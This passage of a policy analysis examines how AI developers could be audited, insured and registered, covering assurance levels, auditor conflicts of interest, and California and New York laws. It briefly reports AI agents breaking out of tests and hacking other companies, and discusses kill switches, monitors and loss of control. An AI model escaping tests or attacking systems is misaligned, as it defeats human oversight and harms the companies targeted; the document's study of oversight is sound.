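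For products that change often, an audit opinion could expire as soon as the product changes. This is easy to check for software, because the auditor can publish a hash of the exact version she examined. If the hash of the pump's software is different, the opinion no longer applies. But even correcting a spelling mistake would change the hash, and a manufacturer that had to pay for a new audit after every correction might postpone urgent ones. The hash would also stay the same if the danger came from outside, for instance if attackers found a new way into the pump.

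The usual compromise is to require a new assessment only for important changes. The EU regulation, for example, requires manufacturers to get approval for substantial changes to the design of the riskiest devices. The manufacturer usually judges first whether a change is important, so the auditor depends on it for information it may prefer not to share. Boeing's more powerful version of MCAS was such a change. In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot. It also required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on the agency's behalf. A manufacturer that breaks the disclosure rule now faces penalties, but the FAA still has to discover that information is missing.

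## Proposals and laws for auditing AI developers

American AI developers can sell a new model without the regulatory approval that aircraft makers need, even if aviation regulators sometimes grant that approval without full information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about the safety of AI systems still depend entirely on the companies' own tests or on outside firms that the companies select.

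Proposals to change this differ in who sets the standard, who picks and pays the examiner, what the examiner may see, and what happens to a developer that does not meet the standard.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who picks and pays | What the examiner sees | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI audits (proposal, January 2026) | Law, industry practice and the developer's own policies | Usually the developer, with limits on shopping | Confidential material about the models and the company | A critical report to the board and sometimes a regulator |
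| Licensed private verifiers | The state sets goals and the verifier chooses the tests | Usually the developer | Depends on the law | No certificate |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer buys cover and the insurer arranges inspections | Whatever the insurer demands before it sells cover | A higher premium or no cover |
| California's law of September 2026 | A state agency sets criteria for verifiers | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show | No direct penalty |
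| Recommendations to California's governor, November 2026 | The state | Undecided | Enough to test the models, with full results going to the state | Orders to correct faults, and shutdown in an emergency |

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, and judge the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep but secure access to non-public information. The proposal covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

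The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company before it is released. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone judges a whole system by testing one component, such as trusting an infusion pump because its motor works.

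Since audits can differ greatly in depth, each report would state one of four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Depends heavily on information from the company, and mostly supports conclusions about a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
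| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that a monitoring program watches every copy of its newest model running inside the company. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor on one system and accept the developer's list of where the model runs. At AAL-2, she might also interview engineers and read internal records to find out whether any team bypasses the monitor. At AAL-4, she would have to establish that no unlisted copy exists, even if senior managers were trying to hide one. If the developer owns 500,000 chips and she can account for 99% of them, the model could still be running on the other 5,000.

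No audit available today can therefore rule out deception by a determined developer. This matters a great deal to a government that suspects a foreign developer of hiding something, though little to a customer who thinks the developer is honest but perhaps careless. Brundage and colleagues want developers, governments and philanthropists to fund research and trials that would make the two highest levels possible.

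Even the lower levels require access that companies are reluctant to give. Depending on the level, auditors might see the inside of a model, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power among projects, and records of its decisions. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that nobody outside the company may read, but if the developer controls that system, the auditor is again relying on the developer's word.

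### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Every finding should therefore list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

Suppose an audit finding depends on five assumptions, such as which model is running and which filters are on, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any week. After ten weeks, there is a 64% chance that at least one has changed. A yearly audit would be out of date for most of the year.

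The proposed remedy is to check things as often as they tend to change. Auditors would periodically review in depth what changes slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's settings and its responses to outside users.

A hospital that relied on the original report would still have to learn that a finding was no longer valid, and unlike a browser, it has no software that receives such notices. It would be safer if findings expired after a few weeks unless the auditor renewed them, because the hospital would then only have to check the expiry date.

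### Who audits the auditors

A developer's customers would struggle to judge whether an auditor had done careful work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors. The non-profit could punish auditors, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. As a private body, it could in theory revise its methods faster than a government agency could.

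They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of auditors' work. Money from AI companies would be safest in a common pool that none of them controlled. Otherwise, a company could end up paying both its auditor and the people assessing that auditor.

Some of the paper's contributors would benefit if its proposals were adopted. Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of auditing, and others work at evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research or at the testing company UL Solutions. Because of their experience, they also probably know what developers currently refuse to show. The paper is candid about the limits of what its contributors' organisations can do.

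### Private verifiers with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposes *regulatory markets*, in which the government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. The government would hold the regulators accountable for the standard of safety.

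An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers against set criteria. According to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the idea reached American legislatures after Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a version that he compared to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

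A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest AI developers hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in 2026 under which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that the technology changes faster than governments can rewrite rules. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their tests. This is a good argument for letting specialists choose the tests. Whether competition also keeps verifiers honest depends on how well the government can measure results.

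The government may hardly be able to measure how well verifiers control catastrophic risks. Suppose it wants each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to stay below 0.01% a year. One verifier has three clients that meet this target, and another has three that each carry a 1% annual risk, a hundred times the limit. The second verifier's clients still have a 74% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, so both verifiers will probably have spotless records. The government would have to judge them by more frequent events, such as near misses, or repeat a random sample of their tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

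In the meantime, developers can see which verifier is cheaper and less troublesome. New York's licensed inspection garages faced plenty of competition, which made them pass more cars.

### The developer picks its referee

AI Frontiers' essay objects to IVOs mainly because of their conflict of interest. Under the typical bill, developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them, a problem familiar from other industries. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. His remark is more believable because METR gains nothing by admitting to such pressure, though he did not say that METR had changed a result.

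Reputation is a weak protection in such a young market. Langenbucher divides AI gatekeepers into established audit firms, specialist newcomers with little reputation to lose, and public or publicly accredited bodies. If a specialist firm's whole future business is worth $20 million, and a client offers $3 million a year for lenient treatment, the firm loses by accepting only if the chance of exposure is above 15%. For an audit firm worth $5 billion, that threshold is 0.06%. The comparison somewhat overstates the large firm's caution, because the partner handling the client may care more about her own bonus than about the firm's reputation. Langenbucher also mentions end-game situations, in which a firm that expects little future business has little reason to protect its reputation.

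She nevertheless rejects strict liability for AI gatekeepers and would rely on controls that apply before anything goes wrong. Gatekeepers would have to be accredited and meet independence rules like those for the EU's notified bodies. The client would also need a body, similar to a company's audit committee, that can translate between the lawyers and the engineers. She suggests giving the public a general disclosure of testing methods and standards, along with a short certificate or score for each system. Outsiders could then criticise a method without seeing any client's secrets.

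Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, give them standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit evaluators and fund them. If the clearinghouse also assigned the work, it would resemble the Gujarat system more than any ordinary accreditor does.

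Public bodies have good reason to do the most critical audits themselves, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A public laboratory has no clients to lose, and it can use secret information about weapons that no government would give to a private firm. But it has to compete with AI companies for staff, and it may face political pressure if ministers want their national companies to beat foreign rivals. The American aviation regulator delegated work to Boeing's employees largely because it could not hire enough engineers. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid depending entirely on governments for expertise and speed. A public body could still do a few dangerous tests well and leave private auditors to review ordinary procedures.

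### Compulsory insurance

An AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also has money at stake. If an insurer approves a dangerous developer, it has to pay claims from its own capital, whereas a certifier may lose clients.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on an earlier California report, points out that liability rises automatically with risk and leaves companies to find the cheapest way to reduce that risk. An insurer that takes over the liability can charge careless developers more, insist on inspections, or refuse to cover them.

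Insurers may even have a better reason to prevent harm than the people they insure. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant. This also protects her neighbours, but she gets nothing for protecting them, so she spends too little on it. A company that insures most of the street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread.

Fire insurers paid for prevention when electricity was new. With their support, the engineer William Henry Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical materials. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark later appeared on products throughout the United States. The insurers had good reason to want accurate tests because they were paying for the fires. Conditions also favoured them, since electrical fires were common enough to count, a laboratory could reproduce their causes, and no single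 fire was likely to bankrupt the whole industry. Manufacturers now pay for the laboratory's tests, so it has moved towards the arrangement that insurance is supposed to avoid, in which companies pay for their own assessments.

Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it. They might do the same with AI, particularly if raising premiums costs less than sending inspectors.

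A developer can also shop for an insurer. Suppose fair cover for a year costs $100 million, and five insurers honestly estimate the cost at $40, $70, $100, $130 and $160 million. The developer will buy from the insurer that has most underestimated the danger. If claims arrive, this insurer will regret its mistake, whereas a lenient auditor might not. But claims for a rare disaster could take decades to arrive.

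Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a different arrangement, in which frontier developers share liability for one another's catastrophes and may therefore set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. If six developers shared losses equally, five of them would pay most of the damage caused by a careless sixth, so they would have a strong reason to hire a strict inspector. Members would not want to show their secrets to rivals, so the inspector would have to work for the mutual and keep each member's information from the others. The six might also agree on a standard that suits them but leaves the public exposed.

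### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Insurers do well with losses that are small and frequent. If a company insures 100,000 houses and each has a 0.1% chance of burning down in a year, it can expect about 100 fires, usually between 80 and 120 if the fires are independent. It can set a premium with confidence and notice quickly when wiring gets worse.

Frontier developers offer almost no such evidence. If six of them operated for ten years without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent with an annual risk of nearly 5% for each. The fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover could then be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $500 million. The models would also have changed so much that the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones.

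Some insurers are already trying to avoid covering much smaller AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was seen as too much of a "black box". The article also describes a solar company that sued Google for $110 million over false search results. Claims of that size may become common enough for insurers to price, but a loss of control over a frontier model would be much harder to price, and the largest losses would be more than any insurer could pay.

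That limit on what insurers can pay also weakens their reason to inspect. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion, and there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Inspections that halve the chance would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $50 million a year and expected damage to society by $5 billion. The insurer would therefore spend at most a hundredth of what the inspections are worth to society. The insurer in the fire example has a stronger reason to inspect because it covers most of the neighbourhood.

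Catastrophe bonds could supply more money. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which usually holds it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a regular return. Investors could lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. Regulators could make a minimum amount of such cover a condition of a developer's licence. However, investors would probably rely on someone else's estimate of the risk, and that intermediary's incentives would also need examining.

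Trout (2024) proposes that the government itself run the insurance. Developers would have to participate above a certain amount of *effective compute*, a measure of the computing power used in training. They would pay a fee for each training run based on its risk, and Trout recommends using effective compute to set the fee. This would be simple to administer and would discourage the largest runs. But if the fee depended on nothing else, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for runs of equal size.

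Insurance is therefore more convincing as an addition to audits than as a replacement. CSIS considers lack of information insurers' most basic problem, because they cannot see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. An independent audit could provide this information, and an insurer with money at stake might read the report more critically than most customers would.

### What California has enacted

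California has the most developed laws on auditing AI developers in the United States, but none of them requires an audit, and two attempts to require one failed. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's supporters removed that requirement, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns. CalMatters describes the Illinois and New York laws as similar to SB 53.

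Newsom signed SB 813, the law on IVOs, on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the bill and keeps summaries of its successive versions. In an early version, the attorney general would have approved private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified AI model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

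That presumption would have encouraged developers to get certified, but it would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable. A developer facing $200 million in expected claims could afford to pay a lot for a certificate that removed half of them. The legislature dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear, though courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

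The law leaves most details to California's Government Operations Agency. The agency will consult working groups on standards and designate IVOs that show they can assess AI risks and identify suitable ways to measure them. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any funding that bears on its independence. Both IVO status and the audits are voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register of AI auditors.

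To avoid duplicated work, one provision requires the agency to let companies reuse reports they obtained to satisfy similar requirements. According to Mondaq, these might include SOC 2 reports, although someone would first have to check them for gaps. Reuse will save money when the earlier auditor was careful, but it could also bring the weaknesses of older audits into the new system. A check that looks only for missing topics will not reveal that an auditor used the same tests for every client.

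### The governor's order and the experts' answer

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It followed reports that AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other companies. The order moved the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also told the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on at least four possible changes to the law:

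1. Requiring large frontier developers to have IVOs on their premises for periodic audits and evaluations.
2. Requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file.
3. Requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO regularly verifying that it works.
4. Requiring developers to report a range of incidents in which they lose control of an AI system.

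The order asked about verifying developers' filings against standards that an IVO had judged adequate, which could have let a private body both approve a standard and apply it. The experts would give more of this power to the state. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises their recommendation that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

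If a regulator received the full results, a developer would find it much harder to hide a bad verdict. The developer could still shop for the IVO with the most lenient reputation before an evaluation began. CalMatters reports that the experts suggest the state consider assigning evaluations to IVOs itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers, which he finds encouraging. Leaving this open is at least better than writing into law that developers choose their own verifiers, but it gives developers another chance to argue for that rule.

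The report seems to assume that developers will pay their auditors, since it recommends a surcharge on those fees to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. In Gujarat, auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool. Direct payment by developers would be less worrying if the state chose the auditor and set the fee.

A developer that failed would face real consequences under these proposals. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project says it could also order developers to take corrective action. In an emergency, it could shut down a model:

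1. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control.
2. Their order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it.
3. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed.
4. The state's emergency office would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

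An official whose only option was to shut down a model used by millions would hesitate, as browser makers would if they could not withdraw trust from a certificate authority in stages. Corrective orders may therefore matter more in practice than the power to shut a model down, since an IVO is likely to find many faults that are serious but fall well short of an imminent catastrophe.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom welcomed the report as a "full-throated endorsement" of IVOs. But Hadfield was one of its four outside experts, so its recommendation is not independent support for her own idea, though it may still be right. The praise that the governor's office collected is even weaker evidence, because the office had no reason to include critics in a press release.

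The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, and it returns on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that limits on AI systems designing their own successors must be in place within three to nine months to be sure of having an effect. He is campaigning for the plan, and his forecast may prove too early. If he is right, even the accelerated schedule is slow, because the criteria for choosing IVOs are not due until May 2027.

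### Europe's public examiners and voluntary promises

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate and stress-test them, but unlike some high-risk systems, these models do not need a certificate from a notified body. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself in some circumstances, such as when a developer's answers leave it unsure whether the developer is complying. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and the developer has no say in who examines its model. But because the Commission must first decide that an examination is needed, this power is better suited to investigating a suspicion than to finding problems nobody has noticed.

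Developers who sign a separate, voluntary code of practice agree to bring in independent evaluators for these models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one.

The American federal government has relied on voluntary commitments too. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators may ordinarily see as much as any law would let them see, but if they want to investigate something the company would rather keep private, the company can narrow their access or ask them to leave.

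## Registries of AI developers, models and auditors

Registering is less demanding for an AI developer than being audited, because the developer files a form and no outsider has to enter its offices or test its models. New York will require frontier developers to file such forms starting in January 2027, and California is setting up a registry of AI auditors.

### What a listing can do

If a hospital uses an AI model to recommend drug doses and a wrong recommendation harms a patient, a registry could give the patient's lawyer the developer's legal name and an address for delivering court papers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that American courts depend on company registration for this information.

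A registry could also *record declared facts*. If the developer declared that its tests had found no dosing errors, when its engineers had found several, the entry would be evidence of a lie and of when it was told. But the hospital could not have learned from the entry beforehand whether the tests were any good.

Finally, a registry could make listing a condition of doing business. If hospitals may use only listed models, the registrar can stop a model's sales to them by removing it from the list. The registrar can then demand a better filing, much as browser makers can demand better conduct from certificate authorities. Without this power, a registrar has little leverage over a developer that files nonsense or nothing at all.

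Registration alone doesn't ensure that a developer's work is sound, because a registrar may admit every developer that completes the form. Some registries add real checks. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the American programme for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, in which inspectors confirm what each laboratory has disclosed and officials check the backgrounds of key staff. The assurance comes from the inspections, and inspectors use the registry to find the laboratories.

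### The case for registering models

The best-known proposal, *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly, 2023), came a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for governments to register models with capabilities near or slightly above GPT-4's. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence, but would not hand over the model or the data files. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

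McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, later proposed a registry in more detail. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, file in full only for the most capable models in each family, and pay a fine set as a percentage of turnover if they failed to comply.

Hadfield's 2026 paper places the idea in a long history of record-keeping. States mapped land and recorded people's names so they could collect taxes. Medieval guilds and the first trading companies kept lists of members and owners, and governments now register doctors, cars, pesticides and medical devices. She uses the scholar James Scott's term *legibility* for what these records provide. A state can't easily tax or regulate what it has no record of.

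This history shows that registration is ordinary, but it can still be harmful. Guilds used their lists to control who could enter a trade, and a large AI company might welcome a registry for the same reason. Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI when she made the 2023 proposal, although OpenAI would have been among the first companies required to register.

The argument has four premises:

1. Governments cannot regulate frontier models sensibly if they know only what developers choose to tell them.
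2. They have no good way to find out for themselves.
3. A compulsory filing would supply much of the missing information at little cost.
4. Buyers who have to check the registry will make developers comply.

The premise that governments have no other way to find out rests on a comparison with older technology. A regulator can buy a car and take it apart, but the most advanced models stay on their developers' servers, trade secret law protects the methods, and academic laboratories can't afford to build anything comparable. Outsiders can test a released model by sending it questions, but Hadfield notes that this doesn't show which filters affected the answers or whether the developer has changed the model since. The premise is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

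A filing's value depends on the developer's candor, since a company that hides a dangerous capability from the public can also leave it out of the form. But an official who reads six developers' filings together can learn things no single filing would show. If one developer reports a dangerous capability, for instance, the official can ask the other five whether they have looked for it.

The registry proposal is attractive partly because it doesn't require agreement about how dangerous AI is. Leading scientists disagree completely about this, and Hadfield argues that a registry would help governments decide whom to believe.

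Buyers would have to check the registry, much as employers must confirm that a new employee may work in the country. Even a foreign developer would have to register, because otherwise its customers would be breaking the law. Suspending a registration would also act as an off-switch, especially if customers' software checked the registry each time it used the model.

That check could fail in the same way as browsers' online certificate checks, because the registry might not respond. A company that has downloaded a model can also run it without contacting anyone, and Hadfield leaves open whether such internal use should require a check.

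Hadfield and colleagues also argued in 2023 that registration would separate scrupulous developers from evasive ones, who deserve a closer look. But a registry lists only developers who complied, so officials would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales, to find the rest.

### Four objections

**Thresholds become outdated.** President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. When McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024, no model had crossed that threshold. New York's new law uses the same number to define a frontier model, according to IRMI. If the computation needed for the same capabilities halved each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take an eighth of that in three years and would no longer have to be registered.

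Hadfield replies that the threshold marks the limit of the government's knowledge rather than the point at which models become dangerous, and that it should change as the technology does. This works if officials can change it without new legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. A company that builds leading models this year will probably do so next year, however much computation each one takes. New York combines parts of both approaches by placing the duty only on companies that have trained a model above the threshold.

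**Confidential data may leak.** A thief who broke into a registry of technical filings could learn how every leading company trains its models. McKernon and colleagues add that some training techniques could help people who don't know how to develop a model safely, and that sharing data could encourage a race. Keeping the models themselves out of the registry limits the damage. The registry could also collect less information, but this would leave officials knowing less.

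**Registration may become a licence.** Both proposals reject compulsory tests and standards, but Hadfield and colleagues would ban the use of unregistered models, and the 2026 paper would let the government suspend a registration if it detected a serious enough risk. A permission that the state can withdraw is close to a licence. However, an applicant for a licence must wait until officials are satisfied, whereas a registered developer can sell its model until officials find a reason to stop it. This difference is large for a model that could cause a sudden catastrophe, and it favours the developer.

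McKernon and colleagues deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, compulsory off-switches and pauses in development among the measures it could support. People who want those measures will see this as an advantage. China offers some evidence that licensing can follow a registry. It announced a registry of algorithms in 2021, and by 2024 it had drafted a security standard for licensing AI models, under which a model had to answer a set percentage of test questions "correctly", according to Hadfield. But a government so concerned with public opinion might have introduced licences without a registry.

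**Fixed filing costs weigh more on small developers.** If a filing takes $200,000 of staff and legal time, that is 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for a start-up that takes in $2 million. A high threshold spares nearly all start-ups, because they can't afford to train models that large. Lowering an outdated threshold to catch smaller, more efficient models would impose the cost on some of them.

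### Someone to sue

Hadfield also proposes registering *AI agents*, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. If an agent orders 5,000 phone cases and nobody pays, the supplier may know only the name the agent gave and an email address. A registry could link the agent to a person or company that must answer in court, just as a corporation names someone to receive legal papers. If the law ever lets agents own property and be sued, the registry would have to record their assets too.

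Registries are better suited to identifying who is responsible for an AI agent than to judging models, because the question of responsibility has a short factual answer. But one person could start thousands of agents in an afternoon, so registration would have to be automatic, and an automatic system might not notice that the named owner was false.

### Four registries in law

The registries that governments have set up or enacted are mostly more modest than these proposals.

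| Registry | Who must register | What they disclose | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement | Contact details and basic facts about the system | National authorities, if they investigate | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's algorithm filings | Providers of algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion | Name, area of use and a self-assessment | The internet regulator reviews the filing | Warnings and fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |
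| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Names, addresses, main owners and contacts | A state office, which can penalise false information | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | Services, qualifications and audit procedures | A state agency, which can investigate complaints | Removal and referral to the attorney general |

In 2024, McKernon and colleagues described the EU database as mainly a contact directory, because the AI Act puts its safety requirements elsewhere. They thought neither the database nor the Chinese registry gave governments enough information about frontier models' capabilities, design or security.

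New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's registration section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, and many public companies have no such owner. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or another important fact changes.

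The disclosure statement doesn't cover what a model can do. The registry makes developers findable, and filing is formally a condition of doing business, but a penalty of $1,000 a day gives the state little leverage. A developer that never filed would owe $365,000 after a year, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 19 minutes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a developer fails to publish or transmit a document the Act requires (New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026)). The disclosure statement might count as such a document.

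Most developers will probably file, since filing is easy and the state will publish a list of those that do. But the section gives officials no power to remove a developer from the list for having dangerous models.

### California's registry of auditors

AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed together with the law on IVOs, creates a registry of people who audit AI companies, though the audits remain voluntary. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said the industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework".

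The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) applies to audits of the controls and procedures that an AI system needs to comply with state law. It therefore seems to exclude tests of a model's abilities that no state law requires. Auditors must file their contact details, their qualifications, the laws they audit under, a description of up to 500 words and their standard procedure. They may remove trade secrets from the procedure, and they have 90 days to report important changes.

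The independence rules are the most substantial part of the law:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment from the auditee does not count by itself.
- It may not audit a system that it helped to design or operate.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the auditee for the matter under audit.
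- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the auditee until it is over.

An earlier version of the law would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the auditee. The final law lets them apply for one within days of signing a favourable report. The auditee also still chooses and pays its auditor. Licensed accountants satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

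The law originally gave California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, and it bans unregistered auditors from selling or conducting these audits from that date. The Governor brought the opening forward to 1 December 2027, but his order doesn't mention the ban, which is in a separate section of the law. Registration will therefore be voluntary for the first 13 months.

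Once the ban applies, removal from the registry will end an auditor's business in this field. This gives the agency real leverage, though it must first let the auditor correct the problem or contest the decision. Enforcement, however, depends largely on complaints. Auditors must describe each audit's limits and any important gaps in the evidence, which would help outside readers, but the law requires them to give the report only to the auditee. A company pleased with a lenient report won't complain. The auditor's employees might, and the law protects them from retaliation if they do.

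The fixed cost may be a bigger problem for auditors than for frontier developers, because the law sets no minimum size for auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover that cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An international accounting firm could afford this, but many of the specialists who know most about AI could not.

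### False entries at Companies House

The British company register shows what can happen when a registry publishes declarations that nobody has checked. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company and named Vince Cable, the minister responsible for Companies House, as a director without his knowledge. Brewer then told Cable what he had done, and said he wanted to expose how easy it was. He later did the same with other politicians' names. In 2018 a court ordered him to pay about £12,000. False filings were already illegal, but the government described the case against Brewer, who had reported himself, as the first successful prosecution of its kind.

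Since the reforms began in March 2024, the registrar has had wider powers to question and reject filings. The identity checks introduced in November 2025 would probably have stopped Brewer, who could not have passed as Cable, but a real person could still lend her name to a fraudster for a fee, and a verified director could still file invented accounts.

The old system was weak partly because of its scale. The register holds more than five million companies, and checking each one for ten minutes would take one person about 500 years. A registry of frontier developers might have a dozen entries. Officials could visit every office and question every signatory, so the government could not blame the workload if declarations went unchecked.

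Entries also go out of date. A British company must confirm its details at least once a year, so someone who looks it up may be reading facts last confirmed 11 months ago. That does little harm for a registered address, which rarely changes, but a list of a model's capabilities goes out of date much faster. If a developer updates its entry every six months, the information is three months old on average, and the developer may have released a new model in the meantime. New York requires renewal only every two years, but this matters less because its registry mostly records names and owners, and developers have to report important changes sooner.

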